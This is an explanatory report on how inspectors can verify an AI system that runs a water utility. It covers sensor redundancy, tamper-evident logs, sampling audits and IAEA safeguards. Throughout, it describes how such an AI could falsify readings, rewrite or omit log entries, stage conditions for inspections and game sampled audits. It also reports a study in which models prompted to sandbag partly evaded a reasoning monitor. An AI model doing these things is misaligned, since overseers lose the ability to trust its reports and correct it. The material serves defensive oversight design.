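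*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates detection and recovery to coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable lines. The comparison also connects the control engineers' results to the redundancy bound. The *distance* between two situations is the number of channels that give different readings in them. If up to q channels may be false, the inspector can detect every falsehood when any two situations are more than q apart, and she can recover the truth when any two are more than 2q apart. With q = 1, the detection rule agrees with Mahran's bound, in which a deception succeeds only if no channel other than the controlled one gives different readings in the two situations.

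At the utility, the inspector has the ledger, one gauge and one sample. Right and wrong dosing give different readings on the ledger and the sample, so the distance between them is two. If any one of the three channels may be false, she will notice a false reading about the dosing, but she cannot tell whether to believe the ledger or the sample. A second gauge and a second, independent sample raise every distance to at least three, so she can settle each question by majority.

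So a duplicate channel can be worth having even if it draws no new distinction, because it protects the inspector if one of the other channels turns out to be false. For these two yes-or-no questions, she needs two outside channels if she is certain that both are sound. If any one of her channels may be false, she needs four outside channels as well as the ledger. In general, to detect deception she needs q + 1 channels that draw each distinction she cares about, and to recover the truth she needs 2q + 1.

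### Five gauges and one gateway

These counts assume that an attacker has to corrupt each sensor separately. In practice, several sensors often report through one device, such as a gateway that collects and forwards their readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that their model treats an attack on a sensor's communication link the same as an attack on the sensor itself. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) describes malicious software that takes over one device in an industrial control system and can then corrupt the measurements collected through it.

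Suppose the inspector has five gauges on the reserve, and three of them report through a gateway that the AI system administers. The reserve is empty. The two gauges on separate lines read "empty", but the gateway reports "full" for the other three. An inspector who believes she can tolerate two corrupt gauges will accept the majority reading of "full" and send someone to repair the two accurate gauges.

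She can avoid this mistake if she knows which gauges share a gateway. She then counts the three gauges behind the gateway as one unit and the other two as one unit each. If at most one unit is corrupt, the readings are possible only if the gateway is corrupt and the reserve is empty. The table shows how many corrupt units she can tolerate under different arrangements, assuming she knows which gauges share a gateway.

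| How the five gauges report | Separate units | Corrupt units she can tolerate and still recover the level | Corrupt units she can tolerate and still detect a false level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own line | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Three through a gateway, two on their own lines | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three through one gateway, two through another | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All five through one gateway | 1 | 0 | 0 |

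The same point holds when corruption is random. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each gauge independently, the probability of corrupting at least three of five is about 0.9%. If three of the five depend on one gateway, and the attacker has a 10% chance of taking it over, the probability of a false majority is at least 10%, so the inspector is no safer than with a single gauge.

False readings from a common source also tend to agree with one another. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) points out that compromised sensors may cooperate, which makes their false data correlated across places and over time. An inspector who expects faulty gauges to err in different directions may trust three compromised gauges more because they agree perfectly.

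A gateway is the most visible common cause, but gauges may also share an administrator's account, a maintenance contractor or a piece of software, and two water samples may go to the same laboratory. The only limit Fawzi and colleagues place on an attacker is the number of components it corrupts. That limit is reasonable for a burglar who has to break into cabinets one at a time, but it is harder to justify for an AI system that administers the plant, because one set of permissions may cover every gauge on the network. For such a system, the number of gauges outside its permissions matters much more than the total number.

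### Noise

Real instruments give different readings even when nobody has tampered with them. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which an attacker may have corrupted. Without noise, the two uncorrupted sensors agree exactly, so the defender takes the majority reading. Noise makes all three readings differ slightly, so a difference no longer proves an attack.

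Their solution is to watch for longer. The defender looks for two sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, deviate from an estimate based on those two sensors by no more than ordinary noise would explain. The attacker in their model can know the whole plant and have unlimited computing power, but it cannot foresee noise in the plant or in the sensors it has not corrupted. Some loss of accuracy is still unavoidable, because an attacker can make its chosen sensors useless. The defender then can't be more accurate than the remaining sensors allow, even if it knows which ones to ignore. Mishra and colleagues show that their method reaches this limit.

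Lee and colleagues calculate how large a falsehood can escape notice when noise has a known maximum. Suppose five gauges measure the level of the reserve, each accurate to within 1 cm. Their test raises an alarm when any gauge differs from the average of the five by more than about 2.2 cm. If there is no alarm, any sound gauge is within 1 cm of the true level and within about 2.2 cm of the average. So if at least one gauge is sound, the average is off by at most about 3.2 cm, although a false gauge could be off by as much as 5.5 cm.

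So an attacker cannot pass off an empty reserve as a full one, but it can hide a small shortfall. In a reservoir with a surface of one hectare, 3.2 cm of water is about 320 cubic metres. That is negligible if the inspector wants to know whether the city could fight a fire, but less so if she suspects that someone is secretly selling water.

The redundancy bound has no equivalent margin, because it assumes that each channel either separates two situations or does not. Mahran says that extending it to noisy, graded readings is still an open problem. The join criterion also leaves out a benefit of duplicate channels when readings are noisy, since the average of two gauges is usually more accurate than either reading alone.

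### Partial control

The bound assumes that the system can show any reading on the controlled channel. If the system can only add entries to the ledger, or can falsify the dosing record but not the level record, it can hide less. In this respect the bound is pessimistic, and an inspector who plans around it will err toward caution.

Treating a partly controlled channel as uncontrolled would be unsafe. Even if the AI system can do nothing to a gauge except delay its readings by an hour, that could be enough to hide a brief failure of the water supply. The inspector should count such a gauge as controlled for any question that depends on timing, even if she trusts it for the average level over a month.

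A system that fully controls a channel can still fail to deceive an inspector, because its false entries have to fit what the other channels show. Some evidence suggests that even a system that writes everything the inspector reads has trouble staying consistent. Mahran discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues prompted language models to underperform deliberately on tests. A monitor read the models' reasoning and answers, and flagged answers that did not follow from the reasoning. Among the attempts that lowered performance, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models were unaware of it and 16–36% when they knew about it and tried to hide what they were doing. Most models also became worse at underperforming when they had to hide it.

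Mahran's explanation is that the reasoning and the answer come from one computation, so a model that alters its reasoning may change its answer by accident. This is plausible but a weak basis for an inspection regime. The approval rate was several times higher when the models knew about the monitor and had instructions to hide their underperformance from it. The experiment also dates from 2025, and more capable models may be better at keeping their reasoning and answers consistent.

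### An AI that changes the water

A system that runs the pumps can change what the sensors measure without tampering with the readings. Fawzi and colleagues extend their model to an attacker who also corrupts actuators, the components that act on the plant, such as pumps and valves. If a total of q sensors and actuators are corrupted, q must again be less than p/2, and almost all linear systems reach this limit.

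*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) counts corrupted sensors and corrupted actuators separately. If up to s sensors and r actuators are corrupted, the defender can recover the system's state only if the readings still determine it after any 2s sensors are removed, even when the defender does not know what any 2r of the actuators are doing. In the paper's power-network simulations, attacks on generators had little effect on whether its method recovered the state. In a randomly generated system with ten sensors and ten actuators, however, the method tolerated fewer corrupted sensors as the attacker corrupted more actuators.

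This condition favours direct measurement. If the inspector estimates the level of the reserve from the commands sent to the pumps, her estimate will be wrong whenever the pumps don't follow them. A gauge in the reserve still shows the level regardless of who moved the water.

The number of corrupted sensors a plant can tolerate also depends on its control settings. Fawzi and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, engineers defending the plant can choose settings that make this number as high as the total number of sensors allows. An inspected system that chose the settings itself might instead be able to make some changes in the plant invisible to most of the sensors, though they do not study that case.

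All these results concern finding out what state the plant is in, and they do not prevent the system from changing that state for an inspection. Suppose the system fills the reserve the night before the inspector's annual visit and drains it the day after. The gauge correctly reads "full", but she would be wrong to conclude that the reserve is full all year. A gauge that she reads once a year cannot distinguish a reserve that is always full from one that is full only on the day of her visit. The ledger can, but the system controls it. A gauge that takes hourly readings and stores them where the system cannot alter them would let her tell the difference.

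The system might instead change only the conditions around the sensor, so that the water at the gauge no longer reflects the level in the rest of the reserve. This breaks the bound's second condition, that the uncontrolled channels stay accurate. More gauges of the same kind in the same spot would all be wrong too. The inspector would do better to measure something else that depends on the reserve being full. For example, the inspector could run water out of it at a known rate and time how long the supply lasts, a test the system could pass with an empty reserve only by getting the water from somewhere else.

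## Can logs and databases be kept so that the AI running them cannot rewrite them?

An hourly record of the reserve's level is useful to the inspector only if the AI system cannot revise it before she reads it. Cryptography lets anyone who holds a short value computed earlier from the files detect a change, though it cannot stop a system from altering or deleting files it controls. This check works well and takes few resources. It is harder to keep the value out of the system's reach, and harder still to find out whether the entries were true when the system wrote them.

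### Hashes and chained entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the data's *hash*. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input is one gauge reading or ten years of them. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing one digit produces a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the inspector holds the hash of a ledger, she can hash the copy she receives a year later and check whether the two hashes match.

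The utility's daily commitment in the newspaper could be such a hash. A plain hash hides a long ledger well, but someone could uncover a single reading by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The utility can prevent this by adding a long random string to the reading before hashing it.

A log keeps growing, so each new entry has to be tied to the ones before it. A *hash chain* does this by hashing each entry together with the previous hash. If xⱼ is the jth entry and H is the hash function, the jth hash is yⱼ = H(yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), which depends on every entry so far. Changing Tuesday's chlorine reading therefore changes Tuesday's hash and every hash after it.

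A chain alone does not stop an AI system that runs the whole database from rewriting it, because the system can change Tuesday's reading and recompute all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising and recording what AI agents do, chains its audit table this way but states that a sufficiently privileged user could rewrite the entire table. Only a hash stored somewhere else would expose the rewrite. If the inspector noted Friday's hash on Friday, the system cannot produce an altered history that leads to the same hash, so it cannot change entries up to Friday without being detected. It can still rewrite later entries until she obtains another hash.

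### A tree of eight entries

Chains are slow to check because, to prove that an old entry belongs to one, the system has to send the inspector a hash for every entry added since. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculate that for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, this averages 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Their own method needs about 3 KB.

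The saving comes from a *Merkle tree*. The system hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then combines the pairs, until a single hash remains, which is the *root*. Eight entries give four levels:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Halves | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Pairs | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Entries | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

Suppose the inspector holds only the root, and the system shows her what it claims is the sixth entry. The system also sends three hashes, H(5), H(7–8) and H(1–4), which together form an *inclusion proof*. She hashes the entry to get H(6), then combines it with H(5) to get H(5–6). She combines that with H(7–8) to get H(5–8), and combines the result with H(1–4) to get a root. If this root matches the one she holds, the entry was sixth in the log when she obtained her root.

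Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is at most 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the inspector took a root last week, when the log had six entries, and takes another now that it has eight. The system sends H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). She combines the first two, which should give last week's root. She then combines H(5–6) with H(7–8), and combines the result with H(1–4), which should give today's root. If both match, the system has added entries without changing the first six. By the bound in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

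Crosby and Wallach's version of the structure, the *history tree*, is designed for an untrusted logger. The logger signs a new root after every event, and auditors can demand either kind of proof at any time. The tree can also carry summaries. If every out-of-range reading is flagged, and each hash higher up also covers whether anything beneath it is flagged, the logger can prove that it has returned every flagged reading. The utility's system could then no longer display four hundred good gauges and omit twelve bad ones. But this assumes that whoever submitted the readings flagged them honestly.

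These proofs protect only the roots that somebody might check. As Crosby and Wallach point out, a logger can tamper freely with the entries a root covers if it can predict that nobody will audit that root. An inspector who lacks the time to check every root can check a random sample, as long as the system can't predict which roots will be chosen.

### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

The web already relies on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site is the bank's. A criminal who deceives or breaks into an authority can get a certificate for a fake site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks one. The logs don't prevent bad certificates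 from being issued, but they let the bank, which is best placed to recognise them, look for certificates it never requested.

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing browsers the one with the fake certificate and the bank the one without it. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their audits do not detect this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An AI system that keeps the utility's ledger could likewise show one version to the health authority and another to the city's accountants.

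Readers can catch this by comparing roots. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, describes such a fork as permanent and easy to detect. Once the two versions differ, no later root can match both, so to hide the fork the operator must keep the two groups of readers from ever comparing roots.

Readers may neglect to compare roots, so some logs use *witnesses*, outside organisations that do it for them. A witness stores the last root it saw from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, say five out of seven. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, so the operator can maintain two versions only if at least three witnesses sign both. If readers require N signatures from M witnesses, the overlap is at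 least 2N − M, so N must be more than half of M to guarantee any overlap.

Seven witnesses administered by the inspected system provide no more assurance than one. The same is true of gauges that report through a shared gateway. Witnesses also do not judge the entries. For example, Transparency.dev, a project that develops tools for such logs, describes a log of firmware (the built-in software of a device) whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Its *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run only some of the available checks and then believe they have verified everything.

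### Keys that a machine destroys

A witness can help only when the machine keeping the log can reach it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers machines that are often offline, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts a bank's computer. Schneier and Kelsey wanted to stop an attacker who captures the wallet from rewriting its existing log entries.

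In their method, the wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key, A₀. For each entry, the wallet uses its current key to compute an authentication code over the hash chain. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over after entry 500 can't recover the keys for the first 500 entries. He can delete some of those entries, but he can't write replacements with valid codes. The bank still has A₀ and can compute every key from it, so it detects the damage when the wallet next makes contact.

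This property, which cryptographers call *forward security*, assumes that the machine was honest until a particular moment. An AI system that has run the log since the first day may never have been honest, and it could have kept A₀ and derived every later key from it. The method helps here only if a separate component holds the key, such as a sealed recorder that the AI can send entries to but not administer. Even then, Schneier and Kelsey note, no security measure can protect entries that a machine writes after an attacker takes control of it.

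Crosby and Wallach, by contrast, never trust the logger, but they do trust clients to follow the rules when submitting events. At the utility, the same AI system takes the readings and keeps the log, so it is both client and logger.

### One-way links and write-once storage

Schneier and Kelsey remark that most of the difficulty of protecting a log disappears if the machine can send each entry straight to a trusted computer. OpenAI protected its agents' transcripts in much this way. But according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents in practice write to a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite.

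A capable AI system might still break into a trusted computer on the same network. A one-way link makes this harder. It can be a fibre-optic line with only a transmitter at the utility's end and only a receiver at the inspector's, so data can leave the utility but nothing can return along it. The system then cannot log in to the receiving computer, read what it has stored or learn whether an attempted attack worked. It might still send malformed data that disrupts the receiver, which is a reason to keep the receiving software simple. The sender also gets no confirmation of delivery, so it cannot identify lost entries to resend. Numbering the entries shows the inspector which are missing, but a dishonest system could blame the line for a gap it made itself.

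Schneier and Kelsey state that cryptography can reveal deletion but cannot prevent it, and that prevention requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. History trees suit these media because the hashes in a completed part of the tree never change, so the logger can write each one once, in a fixed order.

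Some storage sold as "write-once" is an ordinary disk with software that refuses to overwrite files. An AI system with administrator's rights over that software might turn this protection off. A disc that really is write-once can still be destroyed by fire or replaced with a new one that holds a different history. The inspector therefore still needs a root she obtained earlier.

### Recorders for AI agents

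Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight kinds of information about each action, including what the agent proposed, which safety rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the agent's chain of thought, partly because chains of thought vary between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log them.

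The recorder chains the events, groups them into Merkle trees and publishes each group's root on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain. If two companies later dispute what an agent did, either can check the record without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. If both already accept a witness or timestamping service, Bindschaedler and colleagues say using that service may be simpler and cheaper. Within a single organisation, they consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient. That advice suits a company that wants to catch intruders, but it may not suit an outside inspector who suspects the organisation's own AI.

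In tests, mostly on synthetic workloads, the full design added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing a root for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In these tests, the design detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. An attacker can still rewrite entries not yet covered by a published root, so publishing more often leaves fewer entries exposed but costs more. At these prices, cost is not a good reason to go without a tamper-evident log.

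Who runs the log matters more. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may be tamper-evident, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that completeness is not one of their goals. Their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but does not guarantee that it receives every event.

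### An intact log of false entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tamper-evident log reveals false entries written by the *harness*, the software that runs an agent, calls tools on its behalf and records what happened. They added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

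They also had an AI model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A model from another company also found none, although it gave one framework partial credit.

Records were incomplete even without an attack. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the popular harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of one set of 28 runs, the record looked complete but was missing replies rejected for this or a similar reason.

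Dai and colleagues then added a second record, which the harness could not write to. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, as well as the processes and file changes on the machine. Their software compared the two records, treating entries found only in the outside record as signs of omission and entries found only in the harness's record as signs of fabrication. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set of runs, an AI model that read only the harness's record detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

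The second record has to cover the right facts, as the join criterion would suggest. In one test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the harness's record received it. The model traffic log contained the same falsehood, so comparing the two revealed nothing. The process log showed that the test had failed, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

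These results assume that the harness cannot reach the outside record and that the operator who keeps it is honest. An AI system that runs the whole facility might be able to reach the record. Dai and colleagues partly checked the operator's honesty by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. This check works when the provider and the operator are separate companies, which they are not when an AI developer runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July.

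### Events that nobody recorded

A log can also mislead by leaving something out. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that signing a log cannot solve this. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log, its signatures and its published hashes are identical in both cases. Any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both, so it cannot establish that a person approved every email.

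One exception is enough, however, to refute a claim that something always happens. Zhao and colleagues use the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. To make this checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. They then name three records, each written by a different system. These are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's log of approvals and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. For one email, the gateway shows a delivery and the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the authorisation server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim.

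Elsewhere in the example, the agent's log has a valid signature but contains three emails, while the gateway recorded four from the same account. Without the gateway, the inspector would not have known about the fourth. She still can't tell whether the agent sent it, because a person may have used the account, so Zhao and colleagues count that email as undecided.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) places independent recorders at five points, including an agent's calls to its model, its use of tools and its messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap. If the agent numbers its own entries, it can omit an event without skipping a number. Numbering also cannot reveal an action that bypassed the recorders.

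A stronger remedy could borrow from Certificate Transparency, where a certificate kept out of the log is useless if browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Similarly, the utility's bank could pay for each repair only after checking its inclusion proof. The system could still log a false repair, but it could no longer spend the money without leaving an entry. This is harder to arrange for actions that don't need an outside party's cooperation, such as opening a valve.

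Standards for agents' logs were still in draft in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that an IETF draft on identity for AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether a person had approved a particular email. An international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend that guidance call for a second writer for every class of consequential action.

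### Committing first and sampling afterwards

Checking every entry against outside evidence would usually take too much work, so the inspector checks a sample. The AI system first publishes the root of the whole ledger. The inspector then draws entry numbers at random, using a method the system cannot predict or influence. The system hands over those entries with their inclusion proofs, and the inspector compares each entry with outside evidence, such as the contractor's own copy of an invoice.

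Suppose 1% of the entries are false and comparing a false entry with an outside fact always exposes it. By the same formula as for random site visits, checking 300 random entries exposes at least one false entry with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%, and the size of the ledger again makes little difference. For a ledger of a million entries, the 300 inclusion proofs take up less than 200 KB, so nearly all the work is in gathering 300 outside facts.

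Sampling works well for detecting widespread falsification but can easily miss a single important false entry. If one entry in a thousand is false, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including a false one, and an inspector needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If one in a million is false, the chance with 300 samples is 0.03%. The inspector should check every entry that could do serious harm if it were false, and sample the rest.

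The method fails completely if the system knows which entries will be sampled before it commits to the ledger. Suppose a ledger of 10,000 entries contains 100 false ones, and the inspector announces which 300 entries she will check before the system has committed. About three of the false entries will be in her sample. The system corrects those, leaves the rest and then produces its root. She finds 300 true entries and believes she had a 95% chance of catching a false one, when the chance was zero. The same happens if the system commits first but can predict her choice, for instance because it supplied the random numbers.

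The system can still conceal false entries after making a commitment. It might claim to have lost some of the entries the inspector asks for, and if she drops those from her sample, it can use this excuse to withhold the false ones. She should count any entry it cannot produce as a failure. The system might also make a false entry look true, for example by replacing a valve tonight that the ledger lists as replaced in March. A dated outside record, such as the supplier's delivery record, guards against this better than a look at the valve.

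Sampling the ledger cannot find events that are missing from it. To find those, the inspector has to start with an outside source, for example 300 random payments from the bank's records, and look for each one in the ledger. If the ledger omits 1% of the payments, she has the same 95% chance of finding a gap. Here too, the system has to commit to the ledger's contents before it learns which payments she chose. Otherwise it can add the missing entries.

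The calculation also depends on how the outside facts reach the inspector. If the laboratory's results and the contractor's invoices come through the utility's own portal, the system can supply a false result or invoice to match every false entry, so that all 300 comparisons agree.

If only half of the facts pass through the system, and the false entries are spread evenly, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. But if the system can identify which facts it supplies, it can put all the false entries among those that would be checked against these facts, and the chance falls back to zero. The inspector should therefore report the entries she could not check independently as unchecked, instead of including them in the 300.

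## Can an inspector trust a sensor installed in a place the AI runs?

The water inspector could rely less on the utility's records by leaving her own instrument at the reserve. But for eleven months of the year, the instrument would sit in a building where the AI system controls the doors, lights and power. Nuclear inspectors have worked in similar conditions for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work it calls *safeguards*. It relies partly on seals, cameras and radiation detectors that it leaves inside plants run by the parties it inspects.

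The IAEA does not assume that its hosts are honest. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that when experts look for weaknesses in a new instrument, they assume the adversary is the plant's operator, backed by the host country's government. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, add that this adversary is assumed to know everything about the instrument except its passwords and secret keys, and to be able to make exact copies of any enclosure it damages. An AI system might be better than a government at finding software flaws and worse at copying enclosures, but an instrument built to withstand a hostile government is a sensible place to start.

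### Seals and cameras

A safeguards seal reveals tampering but isn't meant to keep anyone out. The most common type described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Before use, the IAEA photographs the random scratches and smears of solder on the cap's inner surface. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare it with the photograph. They were checking about 20,000 seals a year this way. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA has since adopted a seal with a unique etched pattern that inspectors can check on site.

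An electronic seal also records when someone opened it. It sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second, and stores the time and length of any interruption. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to prove its identity. A backup battery that lasts about ten years lets it do this even if the plant cuts the power.

Seals protect only the openings they close, and someone could cut through the back of a container and weld it shut again. Inspectors therefore have to examine the seal, its wire and the whole container. For some containers, the IAEA uses a laser to map the dents and pits in the surface and compares the result with an earlier map. The agency puts its own instruments in *tamper-indicating enclosures*, boxes that any attempt to get inside should visibly damage.

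Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. The IAEA sets them to take at least two pictures of any item that someone moves, so inspectors can see which way it went. If the quickest way to remove a container takes ten minutes, a picture every four minutes is enough. Each camera attaches a *digital signature* to its images, a value that the IAEA can check but only a holder of the camera's secret key can compute. Newer cameras keep the key and the sensitive electronics inside a sealed core, so a technician can replace other parts but can't forge an image.

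The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place around the world. They mainly preserve continuity of knowledge, so inspectors don't have to measure the same container again at every visit. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two different devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single fault or trick could defeat both.

### Signing close to the sensor

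A signature protects a reading only after the device signs it. Anyone who can reach the cable between the sensor and the signing device can substitute a false reading, which the device will then sign. The IAEA therefore has to enclose every part of the path that carries unsigned data and inspect the enclosure for damage.

Tolk and colleagues describe a plant whose designers overlooked the need for protective conduit around the long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their signals. The plant later had to install several hundred metres of conduit, with sealed junction boxes that inspectors then had to check. Placing the electronics nearer the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

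Once data is signed, the route it takes to the inspector matters far less. In at least one installation, signed data travelled over the host country's network and was stored on the host's computers. The water inspector could likewise let the AI system carry and store her gauge's signed readings. If the gauge also numbers and dates each reading, she will notice if the system alters, replaces or deletes any.

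Some sensors cannot sign their data, because digital electronics may not survive in a highly radioactive room or because the IAEA sometimes has to share an analogue signal with the plant's own camera. For such cases, the IAEA began testing a chip in 2013 that monitors the wiring for changes, according to *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014).

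### Equipment that the operator owns or shares

Safeguards normally rely on measurements fully independent of the operator's. But automated plants need expensive built-in instruments, and installing a second set can be impractical. One plutonium monitoring system uses 142 neutron detectors that the operator owns and shares with the inspectors. Sharing saves money and reduces staff radiation exposure. Tolk and Zendel warn that it can cast doubt on the independence of the IAEA's conclusions, and can make the measurements easier to defeat because the operator knows exactly how the instruments perform.

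The IAEA's terms for sharing are strict. It keeps the equipment under seal, and the operator may not touch it without an inspector present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. Frustrated operators ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that trusting operators in the way they want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. They also write that, without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when people ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment.

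The operator must also declare how much material it has before it sees the instrument's data, because otherwise it could adjust its figure to fit the instrument's error. One of the IAEA's plutonium instruments is accurate to within 0.85%, which allows an error of up to 85 grams on a canister holding 10 kg. An operator who knew the error on each canister could remove a little plutonium from many of them and keep every declaration within the expected range. An AI system that could read the inspector's gauge during a measurement would have the same advantage, so the gauge should encrypt its readings as well as sign them.

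The inspector can also take a signed copy of data from an instrument that the operator still owns and uses. The European Commission and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for this. The device sits on the line between an instrument and the plant's computer, copies everything that passes in either direction, and signs and encrypts the copy. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues list what each side requires in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. The inspector needs a complete and exact copy. The operator needs assurance that the device can never send anything down the line or interrupt it, even when the device loses power. The operator may also bypass the device at any time for any reason.

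The prototypes passed their tests, although their requirements can conflict. A device that may only listen cannot ask for a garbled message to be resent, so in theory a "P" in a barcode could reach the inspector as a "Q". Thomas and colleagues tried for months to produce such an error and never did. Bypassing the device would be more worrying at a plant run by an AI system. The device copies only the data that passes through it, so a bypassed scale could look like one that nobody had used that day.

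Where the device taps the line also matters. For a trial at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England, Thomas and colleagues planned to copy data from a barcode scanner and from a scale that weighed cylinders of uranium. They agreed with the operator to tap the line after the scale's control unit. The scale measured continuously, but the control unit passed on a weight only when the plant's system asked for one. The inspectors would get a true copy of whatever the control unit sent. If an AI system ran the plant, it could choose when the unit reported. If it could also alter the unit, the device would sign false weights.

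Even so, as the same cylinders came and went over several months, the copied barcodes and weights would show inspectors which ones were inside and roughly how much uranium the plant was processing. *Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)* sensibly presents the device as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments, useful for explaining anomalies.

### False readings at Natanz

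Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant for enriching uranium. It reached the controllers that ran the centrifuges and made the machines run in ways that wore them out or broke them, while giving the operators false readings that looked normal. A copy of the readings taken after the control unit would not have exposed it. A plant's AI system could likewise damage machines while supplying the evidence about their condition.

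The IAEA had its own cameras at Natanz, which reportedly recorded workers removing large numbers of centrifuges. The images didn't pass through the controllers, so Stuxnet's false readings could not affect them. The cameras also recorded machines leaving the hall rather than their speeds and pressures. The images showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. Centrifuges of that type also broke down without sabotage, so it remains uncertain how many Stuxnet destroyed.

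The operators might have learned the cause from a few sensors that signed their readings before the controllers handled them. The cameras would still have been useful, because they were there for another purpose and the attackers had no need to falsify what they recorded. But an AI system that knew about the cameras would have a reason to plan for them.

### What a gap costs

A host can also remove the instruments. In June 2022, Iran took down IAEA cameras that had monitored workshops where it made centrifuge parts, among other places. Because Iran did so openly, the IAEA knew when its evidence ended. But new cameras could have recorded only what happened after they were installed. To find out how many parts Iran had made in the meantime, the IAEA would have had to start from Iran's production records, with little independent evidence to check them against.

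A much larger gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, describes what followed. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

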